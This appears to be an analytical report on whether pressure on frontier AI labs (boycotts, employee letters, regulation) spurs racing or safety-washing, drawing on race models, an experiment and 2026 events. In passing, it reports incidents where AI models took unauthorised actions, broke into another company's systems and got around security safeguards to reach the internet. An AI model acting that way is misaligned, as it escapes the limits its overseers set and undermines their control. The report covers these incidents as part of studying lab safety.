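# Can pressure on AI labs reward racing or displays of capability?

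## What counts as pressure and what counts as backfire

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Pressure is any effort to make these companies behave more safely, including criticism, boycotts, lawsuits and threats of regulation. It comes from campaigners, employees, customers, journalists, legislators and some investors. Pressure backfires when it leaves AI development faster or less safe than it would otherwise have been.

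The same worry arises in other corporate campaigns. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Tyler Johnston draws on experience of campaigning for farm animals to argue that a campaign can easily lead a company "to do more to look better, rather than doing more to be better". Johnston compares this to specification gaming, in which an AI system follows its instructions literally but misses their purpose.

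### Who presses the labs, and with what

Campaign groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI can do little to a lab directly except damage its reputation, and they need an audience to do that. In 2025 the activist Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, "You pressure them by getting some immediate attention." Journalists supply that attention, which helps campaigners reach people who can withhold something more tangible from the lab.

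Employees can withhold their labour. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Employees can also organise. The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) drew 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier companies, who asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. This is an odd case of pressure, because the signatories asked nothing of the labs themselves and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

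Customers can put pressure on labs through revenue. Lee's (2026) *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* reports, using data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day on 28 February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. Organisers of the ChatGPT boycott claimed more than 1.5 million participants (Tech Newsday, *QuitGPT*), a total that includes people who shared a message or registered on a website as well as those who cancelled a subscription.

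Investors supply capital, and they often push labs toward growth or compromise rather than safety. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, and Huamani noted that its shareholders now want profits. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that in March 2026, some investors pushed Anthropic to de-escalate its dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards on its models. Fortune (2026) reported that month that others were less worried, since the government contract was worth only about $200 million. Such demands are not safety pressure, but a lab has to weigh the two against each other.

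Legislators and officials control legal permission, so they can stop a release outright, while the other groups can only make it harder. In 2026, US export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to a July report in Fortune (2026).

### Racing, pacing and three related terms

Racing means sacrificing some safety to develop faster than a lab would choose to if its rivals were not advancing. For example, a lab is racing if it planned ten weeks of testing but releases its model after four because a competitor is about to launch. It is not racing if it releases the model after four weeks because it finished the tests early. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios compared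 their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated.

Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stressed that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Two months later, for example, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (the fit between its behaviour and human intentions). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement at length.

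Capability signalling covers statements or acts that show customers, investors, recruits, rivals or governments how powerful a lab's models are, whether or not the lab wishes to boast. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios described how the news alarmed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for new models. The disclosure also showed potential customers what the model could do.

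Safety-washing means presenting a lab or its work as safer than it is, or presenting capability work as safety work. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the term, adapting it from "greenwashing", the environmental equivalent. A commenter remembered hearing the word often while working on AI ethics in 2018. The post began with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron spent little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them. The post's AI example was a company that trained models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence", though the author admitted to knowing the company only from its website. *Beware safety-washing*, a longer post from January 2023, listed some forms the practice might take, such as setting up a safety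 team and featuring it in the media while giving it little power.

Displacement happens when customers, contracts, staff or the lead in development move from a restrained lab to a less restrained one. The Pentagon dispute produced a clear case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's deal effectively replaced Anthropic's models with ChatGPT in classified settings. Over the same few days, consumers moved in the opposite direction and made Claude the most popular iPhone app, so the contract alone is weak evidence that restraint hurt Anthropic overall.

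### Four steps from pressure to outcome

For pressure to change the course of AI development, four things have to happen in order:

1. Someone applies pressure.
2. The lab responds to it.
3. Someone gains or loses by the response.
4. The pace or safety of development changes as a result.

A lab that wins praise or customers after being criticised has reached only the third step. If the money and attention never change what it builds or how carefully it builds it, the pressure has not backfired.

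Ortutay wrote that pressure on the industry had mounted in the months before Anthropic's six-week delay, but the delay could have had other causes. Anthropic had already paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own AI agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Those incidents could have made the company more cautious even without outside criticism. Amodei said that no incident prompted the later delay, which rules out one explanation but doesn't establish that outside pressure was the cause.

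The third step is doubtful too, because investors may not have been rewarding caution when Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported the jump, and *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cited a Reuters figure of about 8% in early trading. But Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month, apparently the same one, and had warned that safety measures might slow the company against its competitors. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) covered this eleven days before the jump. Investors may have been reacting to something else in Amodei's essay, or to a share price that had dipped below its starting level the week before.

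The effect on the pace of development was probably small. The forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project modelled it, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of only two to three days' delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime. Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. By the same modelling, this would have a larger effect if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

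### The comparison that defines backfire

Whether pressure backfired depends on what would have happened without it, so a lab speeding up after criticism isn't enough to show backfire. Suppose a lab releases a model every six months, critics attack it, and it then releases one every four months. If better tools would have cut the interval to three months anyway, the critics slowed the lab down. Pressure can also backfire when a lab slows down. If the lab goes from six months between releases to seven, but would have gone to nine without the pressure, the pressure backfired.

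This matters a great deal in 2026 because the whole field has been accelerating. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Almost any lab that faced criticism in those months would have sped up afterwards.

Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the pressure, so they have to estimate it, for instance by comparing similar places under different rules or by sorting events by cause. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* did both for AI products that reached those markets late or not at all. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, yet regulatory barriers appeared greater in the EU, probably because its regulators enforce the law more aggressively. In nine instances the main cause appeared unrelated to regulation, so blaming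 regulation for every delay would have overstated its effect. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's provisions on general-purpose models were not yet enforceable during the period studied.

The same caution applies to the ChatGPT boycott. Claude's weekly US downloads reached roughly 20 times their January level, but the analytics firm Similarweb warned that factors beyond the defence dispute may have contributed, according to Tech Newsday.

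### Failure, absorption and harm

Pressure often fails. In 2023 an open letter called on labs to pause their largest training runs for at least six months, and none did. Amodei later wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. The letter's failure to win a pause is not by itself a reason to think it made anything worse.

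A lab may instead absorb the pressure by responding with public relations while it goes on building as before. The result can even be slightly positive. *Safetywashing* guesses that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels, a standard example of greenwashing, do the environment a little good. Absorption does harm when the publicity removes a restraint that would otherwise have worked. *Beware safety-washing* describes two ways this could happen. A company that wins approval with a label has less reason to do the work behind it, and a false sense of security can lead everyone else to prepare less. Both arguments assume that there was some restraint to lose. If a company felt no need to improve before the campaign, the publicity cannot remove that motive.

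Absorption is often hard to tell from real change. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These policies describe which dangers a lab tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. Most such measures remain voluntary. Until a model reaches a threshold and the lab has to choose between its policy and its schedule, outsiders may have little evidence of whether the policy has changed the lab's behavior.

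Johnston's example of pressure that could do harm was a campaign that attacked labs' early safety frameworks with advertisements quoting AI leaders on the risk of human extinction. If speaking openly brings more hostility than silence, Johnston reasoned, leaders will say less about the danger, and labs will be less willing to publish policies that are useful but inadequate. A commenter put the risk of lab leaders going quiet at "close to zero", because they would not want to give up their influence over the debate. So far the commenter has looked right about Anthropic, whose chief executive published two long essays on AI risk in the autumn of 2026. It is harder to tell whether such campaigns have made labs less willing to publish policies.

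### A worked example

An imaginary lab faces criticism for rushing its safety tests. It can spend $5 million on publicity about how careful it is, or delay its next model by three months at a cost of $300 million. If the critics stay hostile, the lab will lose a further $600 million in sales and contracts. Let *a* be the chance that a real delay satisfies the critics, and *b* the chance that publicity alone does. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

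- publicity: 5 + (1 − *b*) × 600
- delay: 300 + (1 − *a*) × 600

The delay is cheaper only if (*a* − *b*) × 600 is more than 295, so *a* must exceed *b* by just over 49 percentage points. The lab can also do nothing and lose the full $600 million.

| How critics judge | *a* | *b* | Do nothing | Publicity | Delay | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They believe everything | 100% | 100% | 600 | 5 | 300 | Publicity |
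| They are often fooled | 80% | 50% | 600 | 305 | 420 | Publicity |
| They are seldom fooled | 90% | 30% | 600 | 425 | 360 | Delay |
| They always know | 100% | 0% | 600 | 605 | 300 | Delay |
| They believe nothing | 0% | 0% | 600 | 605 | 900 | Do nothing |

Total distrust of a lab does no more for safety than total trust. If critics will stay angry whatever the lab does, it has no reason to accept a delay. Johnston objects on these grounds to campaigns that punish companies even when they make progress. It helps to have evidence that outsiders can check. Amodei made a related point when he called evaluators with employee-like access to a lab the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

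The lab's choice also depends on how much hostility would cost it. If hostility would cost only $250 million, the lab will not choose a $300 million delay, even when its critics can tell the difference perfectly. If hostility would cost $3 billion, delaying only has to lower the chance of hostility by ten percentage points to cover the cost of the delay.

The lab doesn't move faster in any of these cases than it would have without critics. The pressure backfires only if the response has some further effect. Suppose that before the criticism began there was a 40% chance of a law imposing a three-month delay, for an expected delay of 1.2 months. The criticism prompts the publicity, the publicity reassures legislators, and the chance falls to 10%. The expected delay is now 0.3 months, which is 0.9 months shorter than before the criticism. But suppose the criticism had first raised the chance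 of a law to 60%, and the publicity then brought it down to 45%. The expected delay would be 1.35 months, slightly longer than if the critics had kept quiet, even though the publicity reduced the chance of a law.

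## How one lab's restraint changes what its rivals do

When one lab slows down under pressure, the effect on the field depends on whether its rivals slow down too or carry on and overtake it. If customers and engineers then move to a less careful rival, the pressure can make the whole field more dangerous. Economists have modelled how rivals respond to restraint, and the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 offer a rough test of those economic models.

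### Speed, safety and the number of competitors

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled labs competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each lab divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which slows it down but makes a catastrophe less likely.

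More competitors make the race faster and more dangerous, even if the industry's total resources stay the same, because each lab puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Once there are enough labs, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off on average. Dziuda explained why in an article by her policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026): a catastrophe would hurt a lab whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

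Giving every lab more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are only a few labs, it can also make the outcome safer, because each can do more safety work alongside its capability work, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't always recommend restricting resources.

The following example is much simpler than their model but produces several of the same results. Suppose a lab's chance of winning is proportional to the share of its resources it puts into speed. If it wins, its chance of causing a catastrophe equals that share. Winning safely is worth 100 to the winner, and every lab loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. With two labs, each does best by putting 20% into speed and can expect to gain 20. With four labs, the share rises to about 27% and each expects to lose 9. But a lab that dropped out would expect to lose 25, since the other three would go on racing.

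Now suppose there are two labs, and one binds itself to put only 10% into speed.

| | Restrained lab's speed | Rival's speed | Restrained lab's expected gain | Rival's expected gain | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 20% | 20% | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Commitment, rival doesn't adjust | 10% | 20% | 13 | 37 | 17% |
| Commitment, rival adjusts | 10% | 15% | 22 | 38 | 13% |

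The rival does better by slowing down, because it is already likely to win and extra speed mostly adds danger. It also has less to fear from losing to a careful lab than to a reckless one. The restrained lab gains too, although its chance of winning falls from 50% to 39%.

The commitment has to be credible, however. Once the rival has slowed down, the restrained lab would do best by going back up to 18%, and a rival that expects this has less reason to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that labs can benefit from credible commitments to slower development. Outside pressure could help, because rivals who doubt a lab's promise have a reason to respond if a law or contract holds the lab to it.

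The model could also explain why some labs ask for regulation while investing billions in development. They may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, as Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris.

### A race with a shared disaster

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking labs would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each lab chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A lab's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a lab that pauses keeps the capability it has already built.

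There is also a safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed, *g*, which is more than 0 but less than 1, so labs can always advance faster than it does.

The danger depends on the more capable lab. There is no risk while that lab is at or below the threshold, but once it is above, a disaster can happen at any moment. The disaster rate, called the hazard, either stays constant or increases as the lab gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both labs' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because the existing models remain above the threshold until safety catches up.

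Until a disaster happens, a lab with capability *A*ᵢ and a rival with capability *A*ⱼ earns profits at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ). α measures how much a lab's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both labs earn more when they advance together. Labs discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compared racing, in which both labs always develop at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, labs that are level at the threshold advance together at the speed of safety. If one lab is ahead, the other develops at full speed to catch up, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait for it.

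Suppose that both labs start at the threshold, time is in years, *g* = 0.5, α = 0.10 and β = 0.04. If both labs pace, their profits grow by 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.04), or 3% a year. If both race, profits grow by 6% a year until a disaster ends them. With a constant hazard λ, the value of each pattern, as a multiple of current annual profits, is:

- pacing: 1 / (*r* − 0.03)
- racing: 1 / (*r* − 0.06 + λ)

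Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the hazard λ is at least 0.03, or roughly a 3% chance of disaster each year. At that level, the danger cancels out the extra growth from racing. In general, the hazard must be at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard rises as labs move further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the rising hazard.

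A higher cutoff, a hazard of 0.05, determines whether racing can persist. Suppose a lab at the threshold has a small lead over a rival that will never slow down. If the leader slows to the speed of safety for a while, it avoids the hazard but gives up growth worth 0.5 × 0.10, or 5% a year. The rival advances at the same speed either way, so β makes no difference. The leader therefore gains by slowing down if the hazard is above 0.05.

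The table shows the results for these numbers at a discount rate of 10% a year. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither lab can gain by departing from it alone.

| Effective hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (below 0.03) | 14.3 | 16.7 | Racing only |
| 0.04 (between 0.03 and 0.05) | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.06 (above 0.05) | 14.3 | 10.0 | Pacing only |

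Between the two cutoffs, the result of one lab's restraint depends on how its rival responds. Both labs would rather pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In an example with different numbers, Fudenberg and Koh considered a leader that slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe indefinitely. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing throughout.

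The effect also depends on which lab slows down. A lab that is behind doesn't reduce the current danger by pausing, because the danger comes from the leader. Fudenberg and Koh add that a slower follower makes the leader less willing to wait for it. So in this model, campaigners who slow the second-place lab could make the leader more likely to race.

Delaying too long can make pacing impossible. If capabilities are far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because a pause would mean years of lost growth and continued danger before safety caught up. If capabilities are closer to the threshold, a leader that intends to wait for its rival may race for a while first.

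The model leaves out some things that matter for real labs. It includes only two labs, and safety advances at the same speed whatever they do. A real lab can speed up safety research by moving staff to it during a pause. But if researchers need more capable models to study alignment, as Amodei argued in 2023, slowing capabilities could slow safety too.

### Hidden progress makes pacing harder

Labs often use models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not know how advanced those models are. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only when the lab deploys it, which is also when the model begins to earn profits and create risk.

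A lab can now race in secret while its rival goes on pacing. When the rival finds out, it starts racing too, but it can't close the gap. If the rival takes a year to find out and *g* is 0.5, the cheating lab keeps a lead equal to half a year's work at full speed. Cheating is more tempting when it takes longer to detect.

In the example above, with a constant hazard, the longest delay at which the labs can sustain pacing is:

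- about nine months if the hazard is 0.031
- about a year and a half if it is 0.032
- more than nine years if it is 0.04

Above the upper cutoff of 0.05, pacing can continue however long the delay is. Below 0.03, labs would rather race even if they could see everything their rivals were doing, so openness doesn't help. These figures describe the model's behavior and aren't estimates for real labs.

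Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting evaluators from the nonprofit METR. Admitting such evaluators was the first step in Amodei's September plan, and Anthropic had begun working with them by the time he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But some older work on AI races found that knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. Even with full openness, two labs may keep racing because each expects the other to.

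### Which numbers pressure would move

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a boycott that cuts a lab's revenue by a tenth, whatever the lab builds, would not change whether the lab races or paces itself, because both options would be worth a tenth less. To change that choice, the boycott would have to depend on how fast the lab develops, or on whether its models' capabilities are ahead of safety.

Other kinds of pressure would affect particular parts of the model. The last column uses the earlier example, where the cutoffs are 0.03 and 0.05.

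| Pressure | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for safety research, or demands that labs put more staff on it | Speed of safety, *g* | Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.024 and 0.04 |
| Customers become less willing to pay extra for capability | Return on a lab's own progress, α | Lowering α from 0.10 to 0.08 lowers the cutoffs to 0.02 and 0.04 |
| Warnings that convince executives of the danger, or a credible threat to close the whole industry after an accident | Hazard, λ | Raising λ from 0.02 to 0.04 makes pacing possible |
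| Investors accept slower returns | Discount rate, *r* | Pacing becomes easier if the hazard grows as labs move further above the threshold |
| Evaluators inside labs, or rules requiring disclosure of internal models | Delay before rivals see progress | Labs can sustain pacing at lower hazards |

The same numbers can move the other way. Investors who want quick profits raise the discount rate, and customers who switch to whichever model is most capable raise the return on progress.

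Lawsuits are harder to fit into the model, which assumes that a lab cares about a disaster only because it would end the lab's profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if labs also bore some of society's losses, and liability for damage could make them do so.

Pressing a single lab to slow down directly changes that lab's behaviour but none of these numbers, and the outcome depends on whether rivals respond. In the model, they won't when the hazard is below the lower cutoff. Campaigners therefore have a reason to prefer demands that affect every lab, or to combine a demand on the leader with evidence its rivals can check.

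### What people did in an experimental race

The models assume that labs correctly calculate what their rivals will do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they face similar choices. They paired participants, who repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.

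A player's risk of a setback also rose with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

The researchers preregistered the hypotheses that players would act more safely when the maximum risk was higher and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe almost exactly as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

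The researchers then explored other possible explanations for the choices, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were a little under twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Players also tended to switch to Safe after their opponent chose Safe, so restraint may spread too.

The evidence that people take more risks when they are behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next. But this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (*p* = 0.048 and 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after their main hypotheses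 had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them.

The game also differs from the AI race because a player's Unsafe choices endangered only that player, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a disaster hurts both labs. So the experiment can't show whether shared danger leads rivals to hold back. It also can't show how a company with a board, investors, employees and billions of dollars at stake would act. Participants knew the maximum risk they faced, while labs disagree about how dangerous their models are.

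### The calls to slow down in 2026

The July employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, described the problem in the models and applied it to countries as well as companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own pause of several weeks. Roon, a popular AI commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether this was a success story for the letter.

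A simpler explanation is that both labs had just had serious accidents. Several OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The accidents had also prompted the letter, so they could have caused the pauses too. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the accidents gave both labs reason to believe the hazard was higher.

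It is also unclear whether Anthropic was copying OpenAI. Anthropic announced its pause later, but the pause had lasted several weeks, so it may have begun before OpenAI's announcement. Both labs responded by arranging for METR to review what had happened and building tools to detect dangerous behaviour and stop it automatically. Because these steps change how the labs work, they are better evidence of restraint than an endorsement of a letter.

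More labs joined the call in September. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

OpenAI had already been moving in the same direction, even though this looks like rivals responding to one lab's lead. The day before Amodei's essay, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had used a recent staff meeting to discuss a coordinated voluntary pause. Siddiqui linked OpenAI's shift to resignations, the security incidents and warnings from former researchers. Employees may therefore have influenced it, though nobody can separate their effect from that of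 the incidents. OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

A lab gives up very little by agreeing in public that everyone should slow down. It gives up more by delaying a training run, as OpenAI did that month with its most powerful models. However, this was another case of a lab slowing down after its own accident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the delay followed another incident, in which an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet without permission.

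Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses "a good first step" but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. The models support this view, because a lab that slows down only after its own accidents gives rivals little reason to expect it to stay slow.

### Anthropic's training delay

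Anthropic later delayed pretraining from November to January, which is a better test because, by Amodei's account, the delay didn't follow an incident. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to other work, including alignment.

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay in pretraining doesn't set a lab back by the same amount. Lifland and his colleagues estimated a setback of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Their estimate doesn't cover the transfer of staff, which could slow capability work further while speeding up safety research.

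Amodei also proposed a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day wait for every lab. Lifland's group estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumptions that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick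 fog near the Grand Canyon.

A lab's lead also limits how much it can delay the frontier. If the leader is three months ahead and the next lab keeps its pace, the leader can delay the frontier by at most three months, however long it pauses, because its rival then takes the lead. The pause would have a larger effect if rivals slowed down in response, or if they had been relying on the leader's discoveries to keep up. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "accelerates the field", so a slower leader might slow its followers to some extent.

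The same reasoning applies between countries. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, wrote that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every US lab slowed down and Chinese labs didn't, this could delay the frontier by about a year at most. Lifland and his colleagues think that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, so an international agreement will probably be necessary. They would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

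OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day Amodei announced the delay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become compared with people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In early December it was too soon to know whether any lab would delay its own training in response.

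### Who gains when a lab slows down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab that slows down loses profits to its rival. Those profits don't make the rival any faster, because development costs nothing and every lab has the same top speed. Real labs spend their revenue on chips and researchers, so a lab's restraint could backfire if its customers move to a rival that uses their money to speed up.

Labs seem to worry that slowing down will lose them ground to rivals. Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable model. According to Lotz, both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Some labs' written policies allow them to loosen a promise if a rival goes ahead.

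The September pledges also worried some startups that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, as Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Their worry isn't evidence that they left or that a less careful lab benefited. The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic with OpenAI is a clearer case of lost business, but that dispute was over how the military could use Anthropic's models, not how fast the company developed them.

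Capital can also move between labs. In September, OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Curry (2026) suggested in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* that this might give Anthropic more room for its own share sale. Anthropic went public two months later, but nobody knows how much of the money it raised would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Anthropic had also called for slower development, so this wasn't a clear case of money moving to a less restrained lab.

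Staff may move to the more careful lab. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a lab can lose some speed and still influence its rivals by attracting people they want to hire. His account is the only evidence for this, and he has a motive to believe it.

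Amodei admits that this influence is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, which gives the company a reason to keep up in the race it wants to slow. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz considers those practices badly inadequate, so he thinks their spread does not make up for the added racing. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a lab can still set an example from second place.

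## Competing on a reputation for responsibility

A lab that slows down may lose business to faster rivals, but it may also attract customers, staff and investors who prefer a responsible company. Few of these people can inspect a lab's work. They judge it by signs such as a published policy, a safety team or a public refusal, which gives labs a reason to compete on the signs themselves. A lab that attracts customers and investors this way can spend their money on building more capable models faster.

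### When a safety label is informative

Economists call a sign of good conduct a costly signal if a careless firm would find it too expensive to imitate. Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using education as his example. A degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if it taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers find it harder to get one.

Suppose a safety label costs a careful lab 2 and a careless lab 6, perhaps because the careful lab already runs the tests that the label requires and the careless one would have to start from nothing. Each lab gets the label if the reward is larger than its cost, so only the careful lab gets it when the reward is between 2 and 6. At a reward of 4, for example, the careful lab gains 2 and the careless lab would lose 2. At a reward of 8, the careful lab gains 6 and the careless lab gains 2, so both get the label and customers can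 no longer use it to tell them apart.

Campaigners who persuade more customers to care about safety raise the reward, and can therefore make the label less informative.

This assumes that customers keep paying 8 even after every lab has the label. Sceptical customers would pay less as more careless labs bought it. Suppose half of all labs are careful, and customers treat any lab without the label as careless. The reward is then the value customers place on a careful lab multiplied by the chance that a labelled lab is careful.

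| Value placed on a careful lab | Careful labs that buy | Careless labs that buy | Chance that a labelled lab is careful | Reward for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All | None | 100% | 4 |
| 8 | All | One third | 75% | 6 |
| 10 | All | Two thirds | 60% | 6 |
| 12 | All | All | 50% | 6 |

When customers value a careful lab at 8, careless labs keep buying the label until the reward for having it falls to 6, at which point they gain nothing from buying it. By the time the value reaches 12, the label no longer helps customers tell careful labs from careless ones.

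A less informative label can still be good for safety. If the careless lab spends its 6 on real testing, a large reward has made it safer, even though customers can't see the difference. If it spends the 6 on publicity, nothing has improved. If customers are credulous and pay 8 anyway, the careless lab has 2 left over for chips and researchers, and the pressure would then have sped up development at the lab it should have restrained.

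Auditors and regulators can make the label informative again by making it more expensive to fake. If a careless lab had to spend 12 to pass as careful, it would not do so even for a reward of 8, so the label would distinguish careful labs from careless ones.

### The tar derby

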